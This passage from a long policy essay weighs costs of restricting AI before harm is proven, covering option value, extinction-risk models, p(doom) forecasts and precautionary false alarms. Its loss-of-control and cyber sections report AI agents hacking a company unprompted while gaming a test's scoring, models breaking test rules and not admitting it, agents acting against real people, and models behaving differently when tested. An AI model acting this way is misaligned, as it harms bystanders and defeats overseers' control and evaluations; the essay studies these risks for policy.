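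A delay may be worthwhile even when a permanent ban is not. Suppose, again only for illustration, that releasing a model is worth 20 units if it is harmless and −500 if it is harmful, with a 2% chance of harm. Releasing it now is worth 9.6 units on average, which is better than a permanent ban. But suppose that six months of tests would reveal for certain whether the model is harmful, and that the delay would lose 1 unit of benefit if it is harmless. The regulator would then allow the release only if the model was safe, and waiting would be worth 18.6 units on average. If the tests would reveal nothing, waiting would be worth only 8.6, and the regulator should allow the release at once.

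The extra 9 units in the favourable case are option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Kaivanto traces the idea to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who studied the development of wilderness in 1974. A government can preserve land now and develop it later, but it cannot get the wilderness back after developing it. If people will learn more about the value of preservation, the government has a reason to delay development. Kaivanto adds option value to the cost of a mistaken permission, which raises *R*.

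In 2000, Christian Gollier and his colleagues extended the argument to harmful substances that build up over time. They found that greater scientific uncertainty can justify tighter early limits if people's prudence, roughly their tendency to save more when the future becomes less certain, is at least twice as strong as their aversion to risk. If prudence is weaker than that, greater uncertainty doesn't necessarily justify tighter limits.

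Restriction can cause irreversible losses too, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a treatment. A company that goes bankrupt during a delay may never return to the market. American guidance in force until 2023 allowed agencies to defer a decision while they gathered data, but warned that delay also causes losses. Sunstein points out that the lack of information that makes delay attractive also makes those losses hard to calculate.

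Not all learning comes from waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting, which postpones benefits, from learning by doing, which may spread a dangerous technology irreversibly. Some flaws appear only when many people use a system, and some side effects appear only with time. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a technology may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Assuming that the company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to gamble than society is, they prove that this limit gives society the best guaranteed result across all the ways the company might be learning. A company that goes slower than the limit does so because it has learned something or expects to, and this never leaves society worse off on average.

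An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), considered only learning by doing and reached a related result, with a fixed tax on risky research and a hard quota on experiments. Both proposals still require the regulator to estimate costs. To set the speed limit, Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator needs a prior probability that the technology is harmful and an estimate of how severe the harm would be.

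### Growth against extinction

For the most extreme risks, *R* depends on how much risk a society should accept to become richer. The economist Charles Jones examines this trade-off with two simple models. In the first, from *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everybody. He stresses that these figures are made up.

Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives at risk. With these figures, that holds until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio today is roughly six. The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose by dying.

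How fast the ratio rises depends on risk aversion, which economists describe with a number, γ (gamma). The higher γ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If the annual risk of extinction is 1%, the best policy is then to use AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, the best policy at the same annual risk is to stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, the best policy is to stop immediately at every level of γ that Jones tests. Experts cannot tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk, so the first model gives little practical guidance if γ is 1.

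The second model treats the danger as a single gamble. Society either adopts AI, with some chance of immediate extinction, or carries on with growth of 2% a year. Jones calculates the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. He also considers what happens if AI brings infinite consumption at once, or if it halves the death rate and so doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
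|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, consumption can raise a person's well-being only up to a limit, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a far larger risk because the gain and the potential loss are both years of life.

Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI improves health. If AI brings infinite consumption but no health gains, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too.

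In Jones's results, the choice depends heavily on the medical benefits of AI, which he assumes come only from the dangerous technology. If safer, more specialised systems could deliver many of these benefits, restricting the dangerous ones would sacrifice fewer of them, and society should accept less risk. Jones also treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everybody dies. He acknowledges that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, which would justify more caution. He leaves out spending on safety, and notes that it may be best to delay AI until the risk stops falling.

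### How long should a delay last?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom compares developing AI that far exceeds human abilities to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that superintelligence could cure ageing, raising the average person's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. If the only alternative is never to build it, building it would slightly raise average life expectancy even with a 97% chance that everyone dies immediately.

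In Bostrom's analysis, the best length of delay depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. It is short if progress is rapid, because a brief wait is enough, or if progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little. It is longest when progress is fairly slow but still worth waiting for. In most of his cases, the best delay is less than ten years. Discounting future years of life generally makes it longer, and a better quality of life after superintelligence makes it shorter. Under many assumptions, he favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

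Bostrom counts only people alive now. Including future generations, which he leaves for later work, would make extinction a much greater loss. Averaging life expectancy would also justify killing 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, a conclusion few would accept. The 97% figure is therefore a poor guide for a regulator, although deaths during a delay still belong in the calculation.

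The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, has called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses some of the group's estimates to study how much a shorter delay could improve safety. Gan considers an 18-month period of rapid progress that would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control. The regulator wants to keep this risk below about 1% a month, but to delay progress by no more than 12 months so that a rival cannot take the lead.

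Without further safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Gan assumes each halving takes 2.9 months if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, so reaching the limit would take about 17 of the company's 30 months. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. A workable plan needs productivity up to 21% above that minimum.

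If safety research is as productive as this plan requires, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years, including all of it in the first two. At the productivity Gan assumes, the smallest loss under any version of the plan is 4.1%. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If losing control meant extinction, the remaining 8% risk would still exceed the 4.9% that is acceptable in Jones's model for faster growth alone when γ is 2.

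### Where the calculation breaks down

Break-even analysis and Kaivanto's rule both treat the cost of a catastrophe as a single number. This is reasonable when outcomes cluster around an average, as people's heights do. But many disasters have fat tails, meaning that extreme events are far more common than a bell curve would predict. Phillips-Robins notes that the largest monthly rise in American share prices between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%, whereas a bell curve with the same average and spread would predict about 16%. Similarly, the worst few pandemics account for most pandemic deaths. The average cost of a pandemic therefore depends mainly on events so rare that there is little data about them.

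The economist Martin Weitzman showed that fat tails can make the calculation fail. Under certain assumptions about uncertainty and risk aversion, the expected loss is infinite, which implies that society should spend almost everything it has to prevent the catastrophe. Setting a maximum loss, such as the value of human survival, avoids this result, but the answer then depends heavily on that maximum. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of extinction at no less than $600 trillion. At that figure, a restriction costing $1 billion would be worthwhile if it removed a 1 in 600,000 risk of extinction, but nobody can estimate a probability that small for AI.

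Phillips-Robins calls it fanaticism when tiny, uncertain probabilities of enormous losses outweigh everything else. He replies that a more extravagant claim should usually receive a lower probability. If officials start with reasonable expectations about what regulations can achieve, a poorly supported claim that a rule will save billions of lives should make them suspect a mistake in the analysis. In some statistical models, the expected value of a policy even falls as its supporters claim larger benefits for it. This is a good reason to distrust a calculation that depends on one vast number, but a weaker reason to dismiss a danger for which there is independent evidence.

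Kaivanto expects opposing interest groups to contest the four costs, the quality of the science and how much surprise a regulator should tolerate. Some of this disagreement is about values. Jones observes that poorer people gain more from extra consumption and may reasonably accept more risk than richer people, so there may be no single *R* for a whole society, let alone for the world. The method is even harder to apply to general-purpose models, because nobody can list everything people will do with them. Kaivanto concludes that the method, including its justification for regulatory sandboxes, works for particular applications of these models but not for the models themselves. A regulator could more easily use it to assess a limit on virology functions than to assess a halt in training.

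Phillips-Robins would keep cost-benefit analysis but stop agencies from relying on it alone. When he wrote in 2022, American agencies had published no cost-benefit assessment of rules against misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend). The Supreme Court had also allowed agencies to treat some small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero. He proposed amending Circular A-4, the White House's guidance on analysing regulations, so that agencies would estimate the costs and benefits of policies on catastrophic risks and show how uncertain those estimates were. If a conclusion depended on a very low probability of a very large loss, the agency would also have to provide a convincing written justification for the policy. He also proposed an executive order requiring agencies to report each year on the catastrophic risks in their field, with experts' estimates and proposals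 for reducing them.

If the regulator had to give written reasons for delaying the model, it would have to explain how the model could help somebody cause an epidemic, why six months would reduce that danger, and what patients would lose in the meantime. The biologists and the company could then challenge each step, which is difficult when the only justification is a tiny probability multiplied by $600 trillion. Written reasons cannot settle what *R* should be, though, and officials may still give too much weight to a vivid story about an AI catastrophe.

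## How strong is the evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe?

Break-even analysis requires at least a rough idea of how likely a catastrophe is. People who work on AI often give a personal estimate, called p(doom), of the chance that it will wipe out humanity or do comparable damage. Researchers can also measure what AI models can do and record what goes wrong when people run them. This evidence is more reliable, but it concerns much smaller harms.

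### Can anyone estimate the probability of extinction?

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and people with a strong record of forecasting estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They spent months trying to persuade one another. Their final estimates were far apart:

| | Low end (25th percentile) | Median | High end (75th percentile) |
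|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasting experts | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider this the best forecasting exercise of its kind, but still think governments should ignore the estimates. The high-end AI expert's estimate and the low-end forecaster's differed by a factor of at least 100, and few participants changed their minds after debating. The reasons they gave were mostly speculation that anyone could have offered.

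A forecaster could justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases. Insurers, for example, estimate your risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a reference class always takes some judgement. No country had left the euro when forecasters asked whether Greece would, but they could still look at failed negotiations or at countries that had withdrawn from treaties. For AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence of whether anyone will build an AI that far exceeds human abilities, or lose control of it.

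A good theory can make up for a lack of similar cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. No comparable theory exists for AI, because the danger depends on technical progress and on how governments respond to it, neither of which follows known physical laws.

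A forecaster's track record is little help in judging their estimates of rare events, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. Two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%, and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. To be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would get the better score, you would need to compare about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. An excellent record of predicting elections therefore doesn't show that somebody's estimate of extinction risk is close to right. Some scoring rules also encourage high guesses, because a forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero gets an infinite penalty if it happens.

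This argument about scoring is the strongest part of their case. They are less convincing in arguing that the published figures are probably too high. They plausibly suggest that people who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. But they decline to examine why forecasters might underestimate the danger, on the grounds that those who want restrictions must justify their numbers. Supporters of strong precaution would dispute that assumption about the burden of proof.

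The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that extinction by AI looks unprecedented only if one treats it as a single event. He divides it into three developments and finds partial precedents for each:

- Somebody builds an AI with general abilities beyond those of humans. Computers already exceed us at chess, Go and many standardised tests.
- The AI's goals conflict with ours. One existing system, trained to sort data quickly, deleted the data instead.
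- Humanity dies out as a result. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have gone extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

One can then estimate a probability for each step, given the ones before it, and multiply the three. This organises the argument sensibly and shows people which step they disagree about. But multiplying compounds the errors. If each estimate could be five times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 125 in either direction. Tokson's precedents make each step easier to believe, but they don't yield a probability, and he doesn't offer one.

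He does cite a survey in which, he says, most AI experts gave a probability of at least 10% to human extinction or something equivalent. But the median among AI experts in the 2022 tournament was 3%, so fewer than half of them can have given 10% or more. Whether most experts put the risk that high therefore depends on which experts are asked.

Tokson has a better argument against the political principle behind the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson points out that this would invalidate a great many existing laws. Narayanan and Kapoor do favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the danger were negligible, but they reject restrictions on AI development because they think these would probably increase the risk of extinction. That claim is also a forecast about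 an unprecedented situation, so it needs the same kind of support that they demand for everybody else's forecasts.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that part of the disagreement comes from asking for a probability at all. Readers cannot tell from a single figure whether an expert has studied the matter thoroughly or knows almost nothing about it.

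Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank. If someone asks how strong the evidence is that a star will come up, the answer is 1/6, because you know of one star on six sides. If they ask how likely a star could be, the answer is 4/6, because the three hidden sides might all have stars. If they ask for a probability, you might say 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have stars. All three answers are reasonable, and they differ because you don't know what is on the hidden sides.

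Lohn describes such a state of knowledge with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (*C*), certainty that it will not (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). For the die, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He then uses two terms from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence for the event (*C*), and plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it (1 − *N*). The probability depends only on the evidence and equals *C*/(*C* + *N*).

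Now suppose an expert puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%. Lohn gives two of the many states of knowledge that would produce this figure:

| [*C*, *N*, *I*] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

The first expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks extinction probably won't happen. The second has almost no evidence either way, and the little there is splits one to three.

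A regulator with a break-even probability of 1% would restrict AI based on either expert's estimate, but should trust the second expert's much less. Suppose a new, independent study provides modest evidence against a catastrophe, [0, 0.1, 0.9] in Lohn's notation. Under either of the two main rules he describes for combining evidence, the first expert's probability falls from 25% to 23%, and the second's falls to about 0.9%, below the break-even point. Further research is therefore worth far more to the regulator in the second case, and a costly permanent restriction is harder to defend.

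Lohn applies the idea to a study in which a "concerned" group put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.25 and a "skeptic" group put it at 0.001. In principle, the two groups could have the same Belief. The skeptics' numbers might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree about the case for catastrophe and disagree only about how much evidence there is against it. Lohn doubts this, because the concerned group was impressed that more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones extinct, while the skeptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The groups therefore probably differed in Belief too. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. But nobody asked the participants how much they thought they didn't know.

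The method has its own problems. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they leave the remaining 85% and 80% unassigned because they don't know, their combined Belief is 0.32 and their combined Plausibility is 1. If they instead assign the remainder to no catastrophe, one rule for combining their views gives 0.042 for both measures, and another gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Lohn admits that this variety is an important shortcoming, and that experts might be even worse at estimating Belief than probability because they have had less practice.

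Plausibility could also mislead politicians. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and more aggressive policy. But any danger that nobody has studied, however far-fetched, will have a Plausibility close to 1. A high Plausibility with a low Belief justifies investigating a danger but only weakly supports restrictions. Policymakers can avoid this problem by following Lohn's simple advice to ask experts who give them a probability how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

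### Cyberattacks

The evidence is strongest for the harms that have already occurred. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026 by more than 100 experts, describes the evidence on the newest risks as uneven but robust in some areas, including AI-generated media and cybersecurity. Criminals use general-purpose AI in attacks, and underground markets sell ready-made AI tools that require less skill, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), from the Office of the Chair of the report. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the computer scientist who chairs the report mentions attacks in late 2025 in which a group allegedly backed by the Chinese state used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. AI-assisted cyberattacks are therefore a demonstrated risk, but it is uncertain whether they could become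 catastrophic.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested how well frontier models can attack simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, by themselves. One range imitates a 32-step attack on a company, and another imitates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) gives the results that AISI published in May 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Claude Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the industrial attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance, but both can clearly complete a long attack in a simulation.

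Models are also improving quickly at cyber tasks. AISI estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted. They succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks in the set, so AISI needs harder ones to measure further progress.

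These tests give the attacker a large head start because they begin after it has gained initial access to the network. AISI also says the tests do not show how models would perform against companies that actively defend themselves. Some evidence on real targets came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

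That incident showed that AI agents can be dangerous outside simulations. But an intrusion at one technology company is far less severe than an attack that cuts off a country's electricity or closes its hospitals. To cause a catastrophe, attackers would have to penetrate many defended systems and do damage that engineers could not quickly repair. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. No test has yet measured whether attackers or defenders gain more.

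### Loss of control

The Hugging Face attack also matters because nobody had told the agents to carry it out. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

AISI had found similar behaviour on a smaller scale. In July 2026 The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* described tests in which five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to solve cyber tasks under clear rules. Every model broke the rules unprompted in some runs, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, since AISI's automated monitor could have missed some cases. When researchers asked the models afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. AISI found no clear link between a model's abilities and how often it cheated, and it attributes much of the variation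 to training methods. This is fairly encouraging, because it suggests that developers can reduce cheating without making their models weaker.

A more serious incident followed in AISI's own tests, when agents with internet access went beyond the task researchers had set and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says this happened in a small number of runs and was one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and improved its security before resuming most of its work.

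The incidents fall short of the catastrophe that some researchers fear, but they support part of Bostrom's argument that a highly capable system would resist shutdown and acquire resources. They show that an agent pursuing an ordinary goal will sometimes do things its operators never authorised, including harmful ones, but none shows an agent with aims that outlast its task or the ability to keep running after people try to shut it down. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* describes an AISI test of an Anthropic model in which researchers simply halted the exercise after about an hour.

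These test results are hard to apply elsewhere because AISI's researchers remove many of the restrictions on public versions of the models and set tasks that involve attacking computer systems. An office worker who asks a model to summarise a report should not expect it to break the rules one time in ten. On the other hand, the International AI Safety Report warns that some models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a car or a drug.

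Bengio told Transformer in February 2026, before these incidents, that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Unauthorised action by AI agents is now a demonstrated risk. A permanent loss of human control is still speculative, but researchers have now observed the behaviour that part of the argument for it depends on.

### Biological weapons

The evidence is much weaker for biology than for cyberattacks. In 2025 several companies released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not establish that the models can help, although people often describe the result that way in public debate. In Lohn's terms, the result leaves the Plausibility of the danger high and adds little to Belief.

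A randomised trial provides more direct evidence. In 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to have either access to AI models or only the internet, and measured how many completed a set of relevant laboratory tasks. In the AI group 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Many models do well in written biology exams, but that evidently does not mean they can guide an untrained person through practical work.

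The trial does not rule out that AI helps. The percentages correspond to about four successes in one group and five in the other. By a standard calculation, numbers this small are consistent with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters to nearly tripling it. The tasks were so hard that almost everyone failed, which made any effect difficult to detect. The researchers also used models from mid-2025, and no one has published a similar trial with the much stronger models of 2026. Because the participants were novices, the trial also did not measure how much the models would help a trained biologist, who might be the more dangerous user.

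Even if such a trial found a large effect, a person who had mastered the laboratory work would still have to obtain the materials, produce a pathogen that spreads, and avoid being caught before they could cause an epidemic. But an epidemic could kill millions, so the cost ratio *R* is high. A regulator might therefore reasonably restrict a model's advanced biology functions on this evidence, provided the restriction did little harm. In the earlier example of the company with a new model, the trial gives the regulator a reason to doubt the biologists' fear, but not enough reason to dismiss it. A good use of a six-month delay would be to repeat the trial with the new model and many more people.

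### AI research that speeds itself up

Some researchers fear that AI systems will begin to improve AI systems, and that their abilities will then grow faster than anyone can test or regulate them. This would make the other dangers arrive sooner and leave less time to correct a mistaken approval, though it would not be a catastrophe in itself.

Most of the relevant figures come from AI companies themselves. Anthropic says that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it adopted in May 2026. It also says that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, although it used its own models to make that assessment. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its priorities and had to intervene in more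 than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

Outside the companies, METR has found that the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024, Help Net Security reports. But software engineering is only part of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both sets of results. The writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's scores on real research tasks as showing no improvement in 2026.

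The companies' figures also measure how much of the work AI does, not how fast research advances. If people still have to decide which experiments are worth running and wait for computers to finish them, a company could automate most of its programming and make discoveries only slightly faster. Nobody has yet shown that each generation of AI shortens the time needed to build the next by enough to cause runaway progress. The companies' incentives are mixed, since claims of rapid progress can attract both investors and regulators. Runaway progress is still a speculative risk, supported by a trend that has lasted only a few years.

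### How much proof should a restriction need?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says regulators face an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first. The dilemma is most severe where scientific understanding is weakest, and for AI, those are also the areas where people fear the worst outcomes.

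One response is to require more evidence for rules that are costly or hard to reverse. In 2024, 17 researchers, most of them prominent computer scientists, argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard. A year later, many of them argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it, and that policymakers should look for ways to get evidence faster where experts disagree. According to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, they also want governments to help scientists reach a consensus, including on what remains uncertain.

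Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that a high standard of proof can prevent people from gathering the evidence needed to meet it. They argue that the available evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure and that companies are willing to disclose. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's new chatbot, Bing Chat, threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other researchers could not learn from the failure. Companies also have a reason not to write down the dangers they notice, because the documents could later be used against them in court.

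A good safety record can mislead too. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it exploded during launch in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say that those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. The example is a useful warning about AI systems that have worked well so far, but it does not show that AI is more like *Challenger* than like the many machines that kept working.

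Casper and colleagues also accuse industry of using calls for more research to delay regulation, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did. They note that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to technology companies. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI businesses. The article's website later acknowledged that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not say what they were. The authors should have disclosed these interests, and readers have good reason to examine the argument more carefully, but the ties don't make it wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about the other side, saying that a high p(doom) has become a way to signal loyalty to the AI safety community. The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels also relies on cases where the warnings turned out to be right, so it doesn't show how often warnings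 about new technologies turn out to be wrong.

The most useful contribution from Casper and colleagues is a distinction between two kinds of rules. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use or delaying a release. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them register large models, assess risks, report incidents or let outsiders examine their work. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason against postponing process regulation, because such rules would improve that understanding. Randall makes the same exception for remedies that produce evidence.

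Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules that governments could adopt without waiting for proof of any particular danger. They describe the downside of the lightest rules, such as registration, as practically negligible, since the worst result is unnecessary paperwork. The downside of requiring independent risk assessments is less obviously negligible, because these take skilled people and time. They answer that the leading developers have already promised to carry out risk assessments. If so, a law requiring them would cost those developers little and would mainly affect companies that had made no such promise or wanted to abandon it.

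The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues want policy to generate evidence, and Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can justify waiting before a ban. The hard case is a costly restriction against a danger that might give no clear warning. If an AI could escape human control permanently, the first conclusive evidence might be the catastrophe itself, and a regulator who waited for demonstrated harm would act too late. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this difficulty. But if supporters of a restriction say that no evidence could count against it, they could use the same argument for any restriction.

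A regulator can avoid both errors by asking each side in advance which findings, short of a catastrophe, would change its mind. In biology, such a finding might be a larger trial in which novices with a current model did much better than novices without one. For loss of control, it might be an agent that kept evading its operators after they tried to stop it. Those who favour a restriction should say which results would persuade them to lift it.

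However, AISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers for access to the models it tests. In September 2026 it said that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1. According to reports the same month, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. By October the British government had announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the minister responsible was cautious about whether the arrangement would last, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. If regulators require strong evidence before imposing a restriction while access remains voluntary, a developer can avoid the restriction by refusing to give testers access.

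## What happened when other technologies were restricted before harm was proven?

Direct evidence about AI catastrophes is scarce, so supporters and opponents of restrictions often argue from history. Supporters cite products that governments tolerated long after the first warnings, while opponents cite precautions that did more damage than the dangers they were meant to prevent.

### Warnings that governments ignored

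*Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of case studies from the European Environment Agency, dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, so by the time doctors had counted enough deaths to prove the harm, many of the people who would later die had already breathed in the fibres. The 1898 warning alone would hardly have justified a ban, but it could have justified ventilation and medical checks for workers, which would have cost little and produced evidence sooner.

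Governments acted faster on CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Scientists warned about them in 1974, and governments agreed to limit production in 1987. It helped that a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and that substitutes were feasible.

The agency explains such delays by saying that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, and people know who will pay them, whereas the costs of doing nothing are vaguer, more widely spread and further off. This is only partly true of AI. A developer can say what a six-month delay would cost it, but a patient will never know that a delayed model would have helped to discover a treatment they needed. Some of the harm done by restricting AI is therefore as hard to see as the harm that a restriction prevents.

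### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Most of the cases in the European Environment Agency's two volumes describe hazards that were mistakenly permitted. The editors of the first volume asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Their paper, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, lists 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from four publications.

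Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (a probability of 67% or more) that the risk did not exist. They relied on reviews by international scientific bodies where these existed, then on national reviews, and otherwise on journal articles. Their table sorts the cases as follows.

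| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without any regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

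Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not stop governments from taking justified precautions. The critics' examples of needless worry included 28 real risks, among them global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer, which damages their case.

But four out of 88 is not the error rate of precautionary regulation, because the list is a collection of complaints rather than a sample of regulations, and for 32 of the cases nobody yet knows whether the risk was real. Hansen and Tickner classify another 32 as either real risks or false alarms, and four of those, or one in eight, were false alarms.

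Even that figure depends on disputed judgements. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the review for labelling many highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as known causes. If Cox is right, some of the 28 risks counted as real are false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they are confident that there are few genuine false alarms.

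They also suggest that false alarms may be rare because American and European procedures, such as cost-benefit analysis and court review, prevent many hasty rules. If so, the low count doesn't show how often regulators would be wrong under strong precaution, where the developer must prove safety first.

A larger gap for judging proportionality is that the definition counts a precaution as mistaken only if the danger did not exist. A very burdensome restriction on a real but small danger would never qualify. The alarm over the MMR vaccine, which began with a study of 12 children, would not qualify either. Vaccination rates in Britain fell, but no authority had restricted the vaccine.

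### What the genuine false alarms cost

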